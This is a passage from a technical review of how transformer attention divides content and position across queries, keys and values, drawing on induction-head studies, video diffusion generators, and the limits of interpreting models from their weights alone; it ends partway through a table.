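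The value subcomponents that carry both grammatical and subject information accompany the "it is" pairing. They are spread over more than one head, so a single head's value matrix may hold only part of a given piece of content.

One example fits Fu and colleagues' description well. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. In one of the two main routes to this prediction, a value subcomponent in the last layer carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost". The route's query and key subcomponents are active on nearly every token, so the information moves because "princess" comes just before "lost". Removing the output subcomponent at the end of this route changed the top prediction to "his". But the complete graph for the prediction contains 150 subcomponents, so this route is only a small part of the computation.

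### How much position reaches the values?

Position information reaches the residual stream of a rotary model even though the model adds no position embedding to it. In most language models each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and *A Survey of Transformers* notes that this alone could give a model information about position. For example, a head that attends equally to all available tokens gives the first token a weight of 1/i at position i. If its value matrix passes on only a marker at the start of the text, the head's output is proportional to 1/i, so later layers receive position information even though the value matrix carried only content.

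In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) measured how much of this position information reaches the values in one model with multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design from DeepSeek. The design compresses each token's vector, then computes the values and the non-rotating part of the keys from the compressed version. The rotating part of the keys comes directly from the residual stream. This gives position its own path, but it doesn't remove position from the compressed vector.

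Their model had 114 million parameters and 24 layers, and it compressed 512 numbers to 128. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read various properties from the compressed vector and from the residual stream. The probes used 12,800 tokens from short children's stories, with a fifth of them held out for testing. In layer 12, the accuracies were:

| Property | Residual stream | Compressed vector |
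|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character in the story | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Part of speech | 97.5% | 89.1% |
| Which token it is | 96.5% | 73.4% |
| Position, in 16 ranges | 37.2% | 21.7% |

The compressed vector still carries some information about position, although S and colleagues conclude that it is a pure content representation with position near chance. The probe on the compressed vector was about three and a half times as accurate as guessing, which would give 6.25% for position. About half of the residual stream's advantage over guessing survived the compression. Across the layers they measured, position accuracy from the compressed vector ranged from 13% to 22%. Compression also removed some content, reducing accuracy at identifying the token by about a quarter, so part of the loss of position may come from keeping fewer numbers. Probing the value vectors of an ordinary transformer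 of the same size would show whether this design makes a difference.

The split in this design also falls within each key, rather than between queries and keys on one side and values on the other. In each head, 48 of the 64 numbers in a key come from the same compressed vector as the values, and only the other 16 rotate. Most of the key therefore has the same access to content as the value.

### Induction heads use content and position in turn

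An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the head predicts B. It has to read from the earlier B, but in the first layer nothing in B's vector indicates that it follows A. The most common solution uses two layers.

In the sequence A B C A, a previous-token head in the first layer makes each token attend to the one before it, and its value-output product writes that earlier token's content into the residual stream. Position 2 then contains both B and the information that A preceded it. In the second layer, the final A produces a query for A, which matches the information about the preceding A at position 2, so the head reads from that position and copies B. This head's queries and keys match content with content, but a positional rule in the first layer put that content in the key.

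Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found this mechanism in the weights of a small trained transformer with two single-head layers. They rewrote the weight products in terms of the model's 32 learned token vectors and 32 learned position vectors, so that each block could be read directly. As in the networks of Nichani and colleagues, a single block dominated each layer. The dominant block in the first layer matched positions with positions, and the one in the second matched tokens with copied tokens.

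Muşat and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified model with separate coordinates for content and position, the two mixed terms never grow during training if the weights start at zero. The proof assumes that the vectors for items, labels and positions have no preferred directions, and so no fixed relation between words and positions. Under this assumption, nineteen numbers describe all the weights throughout training. Only three became large in their experiments: one for the positional link in the first layer, one for the content match in the second and one for the output. When they trained only those three, the head formed in nearly the same way and slightly faster.

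The same arrangement appears in other models:

- In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a note by Adam Scherlis of the research organization Redwood Research reports replacing the scores of a previous-token head in a two-layer language model with an exact rule, "attend to the preceding token". This recovered 99% of the performance lost when the head was removed. A simple matching rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, so that head also did other things.
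- In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 attends to the preceding token and supplies the keys of an induction head in layer 5, as *Talking Heads* (2024) describes.
- *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) reports the same order in a model trained on a synthetic copying task. The heads in the first layer became previous-token heads, and those in the second became induction heads, just as the loss dropped.

The third example matters for Fu and colleagues' explanation because it suggests that Gaussian data keep attention positional only if the task also rewards reading from the same relative positions every time.

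Two layers are needed because a key normally contains only its own token. When Maitra (2026, *Momentum Attention*) added to each query and key its difference from the previous token's query or key, a one-layer model's accuracy on a recall task rose from 1.2% to 83.4%.

A second solution reverses the roles. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes it for models that add position vectors. A first-layer head matches the current A with the earlier A by content, and its values carry the earlier token's position. The second layer uses that position to find the token that comes next. For the sequence A B C A, the two solutions compare as follows:

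| | Through the keys | Through the queries |
|---|---|---|
| First layer matches | Position: the preceding token | Content: the same token |
| First layer's values carry | Content: "A" | Position: "1" |
| Second layer matches | Content: "A" with "A" | Position: the one after 1 |
| Second layer's values carry | Content: "B" | Content: "B" |

Both solutions contradict the idea that queries and keys handle position in every layer. The second also contradicts the idea that values always carry content. Purely rotary models can't use the second solution in this form because they have no position vectors to copy, so values that carry content may be more common in current models than in GPT-2.

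In language models, the part of the claim about values has the best support, although the evidence comes from selected neurons, a few traced predictions and one set of probes. The part about queries and keys applies to particular heads, mainly previous-token heads and the heads in GPT-2's first layer whose attention fades slowly. The same split doesn't recur through the layers, because later heads often match content. The query-key products also don't contain everything a language model has learned about order. In an induction circuit, the residual stream carries some of this information as a copied neighbour or a copied position, which a later head's queries and keys use.

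## Spatial and temporal attention in video generators

Large video generators are also diffusion transformers, but "spatial" means something different in them. In the networks of Fu and colleagues, one token holds everything observed at one time step, and spatial dependence relates the entries inside that token. In their bouncing-ball test, for example, each token was a whole frame compressed into two numbers. A large video generator instead makes each patch of a frame a token, so "spatial" refers to a token's position within its frame and "temporal" to its frame number. Both are relations between tokens, and attention relates tokens only through its pattern, so the queries and keys handle both.

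*OmnimatteZero* (2025), a video-editing method, defines spatial attention as the part of the attention matrix that links patches of the same frame, and temporal attention as the part that links patches of different frames. The counterpart of Fu and colleagues' Σ would instead be the covariance among the numbers that describe a single patch, which has little to do with the layout of a frame.

### Alternating layers and full attention

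Many early generators, including Open-Sora, LaVie and Latte, alternate two kinds of attention layers. In a spatial layer, a patch can read only from its own frame. In a temporal layer, it can read only from the same place in each frame. This saves a great deal of computation, as a count for one of the video sizes in *VSA* (2025) shows. The compressed video has 16 frames of 32 by 32 patches:

| Type of layer | Patches that one patch can read | Pairs to compute | Share of full attention |
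|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1,024 | 16.8 million | 6.25% |
| Temporal | 16 | 0.26 million | 0.1% |
| Full | 16,384 | 268 million | 100% |

The saving has a drawback when things move. Suppose a ball is on the left in one frame and on the right in the next. Neither kind of layer lets the ball's new patch read directly from its old one. A spatial layer must first move information about the ball across the old frame to the ball's new position, and a temporal layer can then pass it to the next frame. *FrameDiT* (2026) gives this as the reason temporal attention at fixed positions handles large motions poorly. *Fast Video Generation with Sliding Tile Attention* (2025) offers a similar hypothesis for why full attention, in which every patch can read every other, has largely replaced the alternating design. HunyuanVideo and Wan, two leading open models according to *DFSAttn* (2026), both use full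 attention.

An alternating model is designed to handle space and time in separate layers, each with its own queries, keys and values, but the two jobs still overlap. In *Understanding Attention Mechanism in Video Diffusion Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the attention patterns of AnimateDiff, an image generator with added temporal layers. They changed one layer at a time, making each token attend either only to itself or equally to every available token. As expected, attending equally in temporal layers made the videos nearly static, while attending only to itself increased motion and made the frames less consistent. But restricting each token to itself in temporal layers also reduced the quality of individual frames, and doing so in the last spatial layer sharply reduced consistency between frames. Some of this damage may have come from larger outputs. Averaging many vectors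 usually produces a smaller vector, so a layer that stops averaging passes on larger values than later layers normally receive.

A head in a temporal layer may not read much from other frames, either. In *Temporal-Attention Head Specialization During Video Diffusion Training*, Ha, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained Open-Sora models from scratch and tracked every temporal head. Only about 4–13% of the heads came to concentrate strongly on particular frames. Of 34 such heads examined in two runs, 13 ended up reading mainly from neighbouring frames and 20 mainly from the same frame as the query. Removing ten of the concentrated heads did not detectably change a measure of consistency between frames, but that measure mostly tracked the amount of motion, so the test couldn't show whether the heads mattered.

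### Spatial and temporal heads

In full attention, each head can combine space and time in any way, but some trained heads have recognizable patterns. *Sparse VideoGen* (2025), a method for speeding up CogVideoX-v1.5, HunyuanVideo and Wan 2.1, sorts heads into spatial and temporal types. Spatial heads attend mostly to the query's own frame and adjacent ones, while temporal heads attend mostly to roughly the same place in every frame.

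To label a head, the method computes its output for a 1% sample of tokens with full attention, with a spatial mask and with a temporal mask. It gives the head the label of the mask whose output is closer to that of full attention, then skips the token pairs outside that mask. In CogVideoX-v1.5, where a compressed video has 11 frames of 4,080 tokens, the spatial mask keeps four frames and the temporal mask keeps 1,224 tokens in each frame. Each mask keeps about a third of the pairs, and both also keep the text prompt and the first frame.

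A head can be spatial for one prompt and temporal for another, so its label can't be read from the weights alone. The label can also change between diffusion steps. *Sparse-vDiT* (2025) uses a different set of four patterns and reports that these patterns are relatively fixed across inputs. The two findings may be compatible, since the categories differ.

Masking heads to gain speed also tests their labels indirectly. If a head needed the pairs that its mask removes, the video should change. The table gives the similarity, in decibels, between the faster video and the one made with full attention. An increase of 6 decibels means the squared error falls to about a quarter.

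| Heads treated as | CogVideoX-v1.5, from text | CogVideoX-v1.5, from an image | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|
| All spatial | 23.2 | 24.6 | 21.4 |
| All temporal | 23.8 | 23.8 | 25.9 |
| Labelled one by one | 30.0 | 28.2 | 29.5 |

Generation ran about twice as fast with individual labels, and the results were closer to the original than when all heads had the same label. So heads differ in which pairs they need. Treating all heads as spatial lowered a score for the subject's consistency across frames, from 98.7% to 97.0% in text-to-video CogVideoX and from 93.7% to 90.1% in HunyuanVideo. Individual labels left both scores almost unchanged. This suggests links between distant frames help keep the subject the same.

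The test gives every head one of two labels, even a head that fits neither, so it doesn't show that each head is really one type or the other. Both masks also keep a patch's close neighbours in nearby frames, so a head that attends only to those would do well under either mask. Such heads may matter a lot. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, measured spatial and temporal reach separately in V-JEPA, a model that analyzes videos but doesn't generate them. Removing a set of heads with short reach hurt performance more than removing the same number of the individually most important heads. Fixed attention patterns recovered part of the lost performance, so some of what these heads do doesn't depend on the video's content.

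The speed test also kept full attention for the first quarter of the diffusion steps, because those steps are critical to quality. A layer whose attention looks sparse may still depend on its small weights. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Attention in Video Diffusion Transformers*, found two such layers in the generator Mochi. Their attention maps looked like those of other layers, but deleting the smallest 20% of their attention weights visibly damaged the video.

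Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads*, tested the spatial and temporal labels on CogVideoX's heads by using the heads to copy motion from one video to another. For each patch, they found where a head attended most in another frame and treated the change in position as movement. They then adjusted the new video to match these movements. Motion fidelity was 66.2 with temporal heads, 63.1 with all heads and 53.6 with spatial heads, which supports the labels. However, the small advantage of temporal heads over all heads is weak evidence, because reducing the number of optimization steps from 12 to 10 lowered the score from 66.2 to 50.1.

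### Channels that vary by place and by frame

Miao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *TIMERIPPLE*, traced the patterns to individual channels, the numbers that make up each query and key. An attention score is a sum over channels. For four attention maps in HunyuanVideo, they plotted the eight channels that contributed most. In maps that varied by place, these channels had the same pattern in every frame, while in maps that varied by frame, the channels were nearly constant within each frame and changed between frames.

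A video with two frames of two patches shows how this works. Let the place channel be 1 on the left and −1 on the right, in queries and keys alike, and let the frame channel be 1 in frame 1 and −1 in frame 2. The left patch of frame 1 then gives these scores:

| Patch read | From the place channel | From the frame channel |
|---|---|---|
| Frame 1, left | 1 | 1 |
| Frame 1, right | −1 | 1 |
| Frame 2, left | 1 | −1 |
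| Frame 2, right | −1 | −1 |

A head that uses only the place channel reads from the left patch of both frames. Miao and colleagues would call its map spatially varying, because its scores differ between places but not between frames. Sparse VideoGen would label it temporal, because it reads one place across all frames. A head that uses only the frame channel would get the opposite names. So "spatial" can describe either what a head distinguishes or where it reads, and the two uses conflict in these simple cases. Real heads add up many channels, so their maps can also fall anywhere between these two cases.

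Part of this structure comes from the design. HunyuanVideo's rotary embeddings assign 16 of the 128 channels to frame number, 56 to horizontal position and 56 to vertical position. Miao and colleagues tested these groups in HunyuanVideo, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX and Open-Sora-Plan. When they made every second frame reuse the time channels of the frame before it, the motion became distorted. Reusing the horizontal or vertical channels in the same way produced stripes along that axis. Miao and colleagues illustrate these effects with still images but don't measure them. The test confirms that the channel groups work as designed, which is weaker evidence of a learned division than finding one that wasn't built in.

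The method saves computation by reusing parts of the attention scores of neighbouring tokens. When it saved about 75% of the attention computation in HunyuanVideo, reuse along all three axes gave a similarity of 35.1 decibels to the original video, against 32.4 for reuse along time alone. This shows that neighbouring queries and keys hold similar numbers in both space and time, but it doesn't show what each head or channel does. The reported speedups of up to 2.7 times are estimated from the computation avoided, because existing fast attention software can't yet exploit this kind of reuse.

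### Layers that follow a moving object

A patch showing a fox's ear should attend to the ear in the next frame even if the fox has moved, so position alone can't determine the match. Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, looked for layers that make such matches. They generated 100 videos with CogVideoX-2B, which has 30 layers, and tracked points through the videos with a separate program. At each layer and diffusion step, they compared a point's query in the first frame with the keys in a later frame and took the best match. They then ranked the layers and steps by a combination of accuracy, confidence and the share of attention that went to other frames.

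In CogVideoX-2B, the 20 highest scores all came from a single layer. At the last diffusion step, layer 17 alone matched about 64% of the points correctly, while averaging over all layers matched about 17%. A few layers also dominated in CogVideoX-5B and HunyuanVideo. Some other layers in CogVideoX-2B made confident but wrong matches because they linked a point to its original position even after the object had moved.

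The tracking layers are a problem for Fu and colleagues' proposal that queries and keys should work mainly on time embeddings, because these layers have to match content. The layers that attend to one fixed position nearly fit the proposal. The need to match content is consistent with the results on training, since objects move differently between videos and the useful patch has no fixed position.

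Nam and colleagues also altered CogVideoX-2B by setting attention between frames to zero in layers 13, 17 and 21. This made the model's predictions worse, and they then steered generation away from those predictions. Human raters preferred the resulting motion to the ordinary model's in 85% of comparisons. When the same method was applied to the three leading layers of CogVideoX-5B, raters preferred the result in 59% of comparisons. So these layers affect motion, but the raters' preference doesn't by itself show that they matter more than other layers.

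### Space and time on the same side

These generators handle space and time in different heads, channels or layers. They don't split them between query-key and value weights, since attention within a frame and attention across time both depend on queries and keys.

Some evidence supports a different split, in which queries and keys determine layout and motion and values supply appearance. Wen and colleagues recorded the attention patterns of Wan 2.1 as it generated a video of a car on a highway, then imposed them while it generated from other prompts. The video stayed almost the same except for the colour when the new prompt was for a red car, and it still resembled the car video when the prompt was for a running dog. The patterns therefore carried both layout and motion, although the evidence consists of a few examples. Plots by Nam and colleagues are consistent with this split, showing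 clearer structure in queries and keys and more fine detail of appearance in values.

Values can also transfer layout. Jung and colleagues copied value vectors from a reference video into heads with concentrated attention, which helped the new video keep the reference's layout and raised motion fidelity from 61.3 to 66.2. This result doesn't require the values to encode position, because each value vector belongs to a patch at a known position. Copying all of them also copies which content goes where, even if each vector describes only its own patch. One could test whether values encode position too by trying to predict a patch's position from its value vector alone.

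## What weight matrices cannot determine on their own

Fu and colleagues drew their main conclusion by weight reading, inferring what a component does from its trained weights without running or altering the model. This method has limits that sharper plots can't remove, because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. The query-key product in their design avoids several of the resulting ambiguities, but a value matrix plotted alone avoids fewer. Neither plot shows how much a block of weights affects what a head reads or writes.

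### Only the products have a fixed meaning

A head's scores depend on Q and K only through QᵀK. Let A be any invertible matrix, and replace Q with AQ and K with A⁻ᵀK, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. The new product is

(AQ)ᵀ(A⁻ᵀK) = QᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀK = QᵀK,

so every score stays the same. Values and outputs have the same freedom, since replacing V with BV and O with OB⁻¹ leaves OV unchanged. As *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) puts it, only the combination of the two is identifiable from the attention output.

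This matters for Fu and colleagues' plots. Suppose each token has one content number and one time number, in that order, and write diag(a, b) for the matrix that multiplies them by a and b:

| | V | O | OV |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | diag(4, 1) | diag(1, 1) | diag(4, 1) |
| Second version | diag(1, 4) | diag(4, 0.25) | diag(4, 1) |

Both versions produce the same output, which weights content four times as heavily as time. But a heat map of V would suggest that the first version favors content and the second favors time. Fu and colleagues plotted the product of queries and keys, which does not depend on A, but they plotted V alone. Exact zeros in V's time columns would remain under any choice of B, but a difference in brightness might not.

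Training makes the extreme cases less likely. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026) proved in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* that VVᵀ − OᵀO stays constant for each head under gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If V and O both start small, they end up nearly balanced, with VVᵀ close to OᵀO. In the example, V and O would both be close to diag(2, 1), and a plot of V would show the right preference but understate it. Real training takes finite steps, and in a language model they trained for a long time, some of these quantities drifted.

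Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, checked how well balanced such pairs of matrices are in eight public models. Equalizing their overall sizes took scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077, so ordinary training had left those sizes fairly close, though the factors don't compare separate columns. Fu and colleagues' value plots are therefore probably less misleading than the algebra allows, but multiplying V by O would have settled the question.

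Some common tools do upset the balance, for example when they shift scale from one matrix to its partner before compressing a model. Kim tested how this can affect a method that uses the factors separately. In a sentiment classifier, Kim multiplied each head's query weights by a constant and divided its key weights by the same constant, which left every prediction unchanged. But it changed the sizes of the gradients and a ranking of heads based on them. The original and rescaled models each gave a list of 22 heads to remove, and the two lists differed in four heads. Accuracy was 94.84% after removing the heads on one list and 50.92%, about chance, after removing those on the other.

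### When the products are unique

The products themselves are less ambiguous. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem about two attention layers that give the same output for every input. If all the weight matrices have full rank and no two heads in a layer share a query-key product, the layers have the same number of heads and differ only in the order of the heads and in changes like A and B above. The query-key and value-output products are then the same in both layers.

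The redundancy is also small when a layer has many heads. In a layer with h heads of the usual size, 1/(2h) of the attention weights are redundant, which is half for one head but only about 4% for 12. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) estimates that about 90% of the parameters are meaningful in some plain multi-head networks.

Adding position vectors to the tokens doesn't change this result. Rotary embeddings do restrict Q and K, because they put a rotation between them. Tran and colleagues show that A can then only rotate and scale each pair of coordinates that the embedding rotates, while V and O keep all their freedom.

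The theorem compares layers on all possible token vectors, but a trained network encounters only some of them. In Fu and colleagues' first layer, a linear map turns 8 data entries into 16 content numbers, so before any rescaling, the content vectors fill only an 8-dimensional slice of a 16-dimensional space. In a smaller example, the map copies one data entry x into the pair (x, x). A content-with-content block with rows (5, −5) and (−5, 5) then gives every pair of tokens a content score of zero, even though the block would look bright in a heat map. Such weights don't affect the loss, so its gradient doesn't push them toward zero during training.

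Heads that ignore content create a more serious problem for the search for Γ and Σ. In the earlier autoregressive example, two independent measurements faded at different rates, and two heads multiplied by their covariance. Other pairs of heads can do the same job:

| | Weight at lags 0, 1 and 2 | Factor on first measurement | Factor on second measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, slow head | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 1 | 0 |
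| Original, fast head | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| Alternative, mixed head | 1, 0.5, 0.41 | 2 | 0 |
| Alternative, fast head | 1, 0.1, 0.01 | −1 | 1 |

At lag 1, the alternative pair gives the first measurement 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9, as before, and the other lags also match. But no head in the alternative network has the first measurement's true correlations in its pattern. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the time embeddings are the same in every sequence and these heads' attention patterns depend on nothing else. Softmax doesn't rule it out either, since the average of two valid attention patterns is also valid, though time embeddings with too few numbers might prevent a head from producing that average exactly. So for purely positional heads, even the products can fail to be unique, because the function determines only the sum over heads.

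Less is known about whole networks. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) describes identifiability as an open problem for deep networks with nonlinear attention.

### Rotating the residual stream

A and B act inside one head, but a rotation R of the residual stream affects the whole network. Every matrix that writes to the stream gains a factor R, and every matrix that reads from it gains a factor Rᵀ. In a network without normalization, these factors cancel and the outputs stay the same.

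Take tokens with one content number and one time number again, and let the query-key product be diag(0, 1), a pure time block. The tokens (3, 2) and (1, 4) then have a score of 2 × 4 = 8. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns the tokens into (0.71, 3.54) and (−2.12, 3.54) and the query-key product into

| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| **First coordinate** | 0.5 | −0.5 |
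| **Second coordinate** | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The score is still 8, but all four entries now have the same magnitude, so a plot of magnitudes would not show that the head uses only time.

Fu and colleagues' design blocks this rotation. It assigns the first 16 numbers of a token to content and the last 16 to the time embedding, so a rotation that mixed them would change the input. The rotation couldn't begin in a later layer either, because each layer adds its output to the same running vector. Rotations within the content numbers are compatible with the input format, since the learned map can absorb them, but they leave the total squared size of each block unchanged. Joining content and time end to end therefore has the advantage of fixing which coordinates start out as time, though it doesn't fix what the network later writes into them.

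Normalization also restricts rotations. LayerNorm, a common form, subtracts the average of a token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It turns (3, 2) into (1, −1), which the 45-degree rotation would take to (1.41, 0). Rotating first and normalizing second gives (−1, 1), a different vector. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which changes of coordinates survive:

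- With LayerNorm, one can reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of all of them together.
- With RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average, one can reorder them and flip each sign separately, provided that the learned scaling factors distinguish the coordinates.
- If one first absorbs those scaling factors into the neighbouring weights, an RMSNorm network allows any rotation.

Sweeney tested the permitted changes on seven models, and no output changed by more than about 0.0001. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, changed an output by more than 100.

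Reordering moves a time block without blending it with anything else, so a normalized network has more meaningful axes than the algebra of a single head suggests. But even if the finished network can't be rotated, its axes need not line up with time and content, because in models that add content and position, training can put both in every coordinate. Multiplying the weights by the vectors that the network uses avoids this problem. If E holds the token vectors as columns, a rotation R changes E to RE and the query-key product M to RMRᵀ, but EᵀME stays the same. Muşat and colleagues rewrote their model's weights this way when looking for induction heads.

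### Large weights and large effects

A component with a larger weight in a heat map can still contribute less to the attention score, because the score also depends on vector lengths. If the weight is 1 on content of size 10 and 4 on a time embedding of size 1, content contributes 10 × 1 × 10 = 100 to the score and time contributes 1 × 4 × 1 = 4.

One could also measure content in units ten times larger. Content would then have size 1, and the same score would require a content weight of 100. The contributions would be unchanged, but the heat map would now make content look more important.

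A fairer comparison uses the spread of each term. If two tokens have independent content with mean zero and covariance C, the content term has variance tr(M C Mᵀ C), where M is the content-with-content block. In the example, this variance is 10,000, so the standard deviation is 100. In a diffusion model, C also depends on the diffusion step. A clean data entry has a variance of roughly 8 in Fu and colleagues' experiments. If its variance is 1 when it is pure noise, the same weights give a content term about eight times larger at the end of generation than at the start, unless the network rescales its inputs.

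### Scores that softmax ignores

Even a large contribution to the scores may have no effect, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 52, 51 and 50. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) describes this as one free additive constant for each head and reading token. Any part of the score that depends only on the query is such a constant.

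Even within the time-with-time block, a large weight can have little effect on attention. Suppose the 16 time numbers are sines and cosines with the standard frequencies. Over 128 steps, the slowest cosine stays between 0.999 and 1, so it is nearly the same for every token. A weight of 5 linking this coordinate to itself would be a bright spot in the heat map. It would add about 5 to every score, but that amount would vary by only about 0.004 across positions, so it would change the ratio between any two attention weights by less than half a percent. The same weight on a coordinate that swings between −1 and 1 could change a ratio by a factor of more than 20,000.

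The brightness of the time block therefore overstates how much time affects attention, by an amount that depends on the embeddings. Subtracting each row's average from the score matrix removes the constant and requires computing only the scores. This correction would be wrong for the ReLU network that Fu and colleagues constructed, because the constants there set the thresholds that pick out each lag. Interpreting a query-key product requires knowing which activation function follows it.

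### No scale for Γ or Σ

Since Γ ⊗ Σ = (cΓ) ⊗ (Σ/c), a covariance of 4 between two days could be 0.5 × 8 or 5 × 0.8. Fu and colleagues fix the scale for the data by setting the diagonal of Γ to 1. When they estimated Γ from generated samples, they used the known Σ to set the scale, but with real video they would have no true Σ to use.

No such convention applies to trained weights. Softmax makes each row of the attention pattern sum to one regardless of correlations in the data, and the remaining scale can end up in V, O or later layers. In the gradient-descent construction, that scale also includes the step size, and the sum over tokens has a minus sign, so a trained value-output product could reasonably resemble a negative multiple of Σ.

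A comparison with Σ should therefore ignore overall size and sign. This leaves 35 ratios to test, because a symmetric 8 by 8 matrix has 36 separate entries and one overall factor is free. The absolute size of a value matrix's entries isn't evidence of how much spatial dependence it represents, so a matrix that grows during training doesn't necessarily represent more of it.

### One task, many attention patterns

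All these ambiguities concern networks that compute the same function in nearly the same way, but networks can also solve a task in different ways. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023; not the Wen and colleagues who studied video generators) examined this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* using Dyck languages, which are sets of strings with correctly nested brackets. The string "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model needs to know the type of the most recent bracket still open. One would naturally guess that the model attends to that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such patterns.

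The theory covers two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only each bracket's type and depth, where depth counts how many brackets are open. Wen and colleagues proved that the second layer must satisfy a balance condition but doesn't need to attend to the open bracket. Under this condition, for any matched pair, the opening bracket's attention score minus the closing bracket's is the same whichever closing bracket is the query.

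A numerical example shows why this is enough. Suppose the opening and closing brackets of a pair score 1.5 and 0.5 for one reader, and 3 and 2 for another. The difference is 1 in both cases, so the opening bracket's attention weight is e, or about 2.72, times the closing bracket's. If the closing bracket's value vector is −e times the opening one's, the pair cancels for both readers. When all matched pairs cancel this way, only the unclosed brackets contribute to the sum, and a large enough feed-forward part can compute the answer from it.

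The condition is also necessary for perfect predictions at every length, provided that normalization doesn't remove any bracket's value vector. Inserting a matched pair doesn't change which bracket has to close next. If the pair's contributions didn't fully cancel, inserting it thousands of times would add up to more than the open bracket's contribution, and the model would start making mistakes.

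Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all score differences are zero, and Q and K can be zero throughout. Opening and closing brackets then need opposite value vectors. After "[()", the round brackets cancel and the sum keeps the square one, along with a token that marks the start. Wen and colleagues trained networks with attention fixed in this way and got more than 99% accuracy. The task depends on finding the right earlier token, but the value vectors and the first layer can identify it without any information from the query-key product. Similarly, the ReLU construction put the numbers of Γ in its value matrices.

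### What the trained bracket models show

Wen and colleagues tested whether networks learn the intuitive solution in practice. They trained two-layer, one-head transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and a maximum depth of four. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy on new strings like those in training. Their attention patterns varied with the random starting weights, and most didn't single out the last open bracket.

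They measured the difference between two patterns by the sum of squared differences on a string of 16 brackets, averaged over 40 starting points:

| Model | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary layers, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| Two ordinary layers, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| First layer fixed to output type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random attention patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

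The ordinary models differ from each other almost as much as random patterns do. Fixing the first layer removed most of this variation, although the theory allows plenty of it even then. Patterns still changed with the learning rate and with how the first layer encoded type and depth. Fu and colleagues also fix much of the input to their first layer, so independently trained copies of their network may agree with each other more than the ordinary bracket models do. Repeating the heat maps for several starting points would show whether they do.

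The bracket models also weren't equivalent. They performed much worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, and the models that violated the balance condition more were less accurate on these strings. A training penalty that encouraged balance improved this accuracy. Some of the variation in attention may therefore reflect different functions that agree on short strings, rather than different ways to compute one function.

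A clear attention pattern can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to copy its input, a task that doesn't require reading other tokens. The model attended almost only to closing brackets, yet it was more than 90% accurate. The skip connection can copy the input regardless of the attention pattern. Similarly, a score map that resembles Γ wouldn't show that the head's output matters.

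Their most general theorem is about single weight matrices. If a large transformer has random weights and four times as many layers as a smaller target network, then with high probability one can approximate the target just by pruning the large network, which means setting some of its weights to zero. Only some of the layers are needed for the approximation, and the rest pass their input on nearly unchanged. Since these remaining layers can be at any depth, for any weight matrix one can build two pruned networks that share it exactly but compute different functions.

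This result firmly establishes what is possible, but it is a weak guide to what to expect. It requires a network much larger than the task needs, adds an adjustable bypass around normalization, and doesn't address which networks training produces. It also lets everything outside the chosen matrix vary. Fu and colleagues plotted matrices from all 12 layers, so their evidence covers more than a single matrix, but they left out the output matrices and the feed-forward weights.

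### What a complete reading can establish

Wen and colleagues criticize inspecting parts of a model in isolation, but they say their results don't contradict research that works out the circuits of a particular model. A network's weights determine its output for every input, so conclusions drawn from weights alone can be certain if they account for the whole computation.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer, one-head transformers, without feed-forward layers or normalization, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models' average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers then used their understanding of the weights to prove lower bounds on each model's accuracy.

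The analysis splits the query-key circuit by position. Each token's vector is the sum of a number vector and a position vector. The analysis moves the average position vector into the number part, leaving only deviations from that average in the position part. Multiplying the weights by these vectors gives one table of the scores for each pair of numbers and another of how much each position adds. The entries are actual contributions to scores, so the choice of coordinates and the lengths of the vectors no longer matter.

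In the first table, the score hardly depends on the query number and rises by about 1.24 for each step in the key number. This pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one. The position table's entries average only about 0.31 in size, and removing them barely changed accuracy. On the value side, a token mainly raises the output for its own number.

For the sequence 12, 40, 39, 7, the first table gives about 77% of the attention to 40, 23% to 39, and almost none to 12 or 7. The head copies the numbers in those proportions, so 40 contributes the most to its output. Here queries and keys handle content, and neither they nor the values make much use of position. That suits the task of finding the largest number, which doesn't depend on order.

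To turn this reading into a guarantee, Gross and colleagues assumed the worst about whatever they hadn't explained. The position table is small but not zero, so the proof uses the least favourable order of the four numbers. Attention takes a weighted average, which lets a sequence with many different numbers inherit its correctness from simpler ones with at most three. Proofs that rely on more of the interpretation need less computation, but their guarantees are weaker:

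| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
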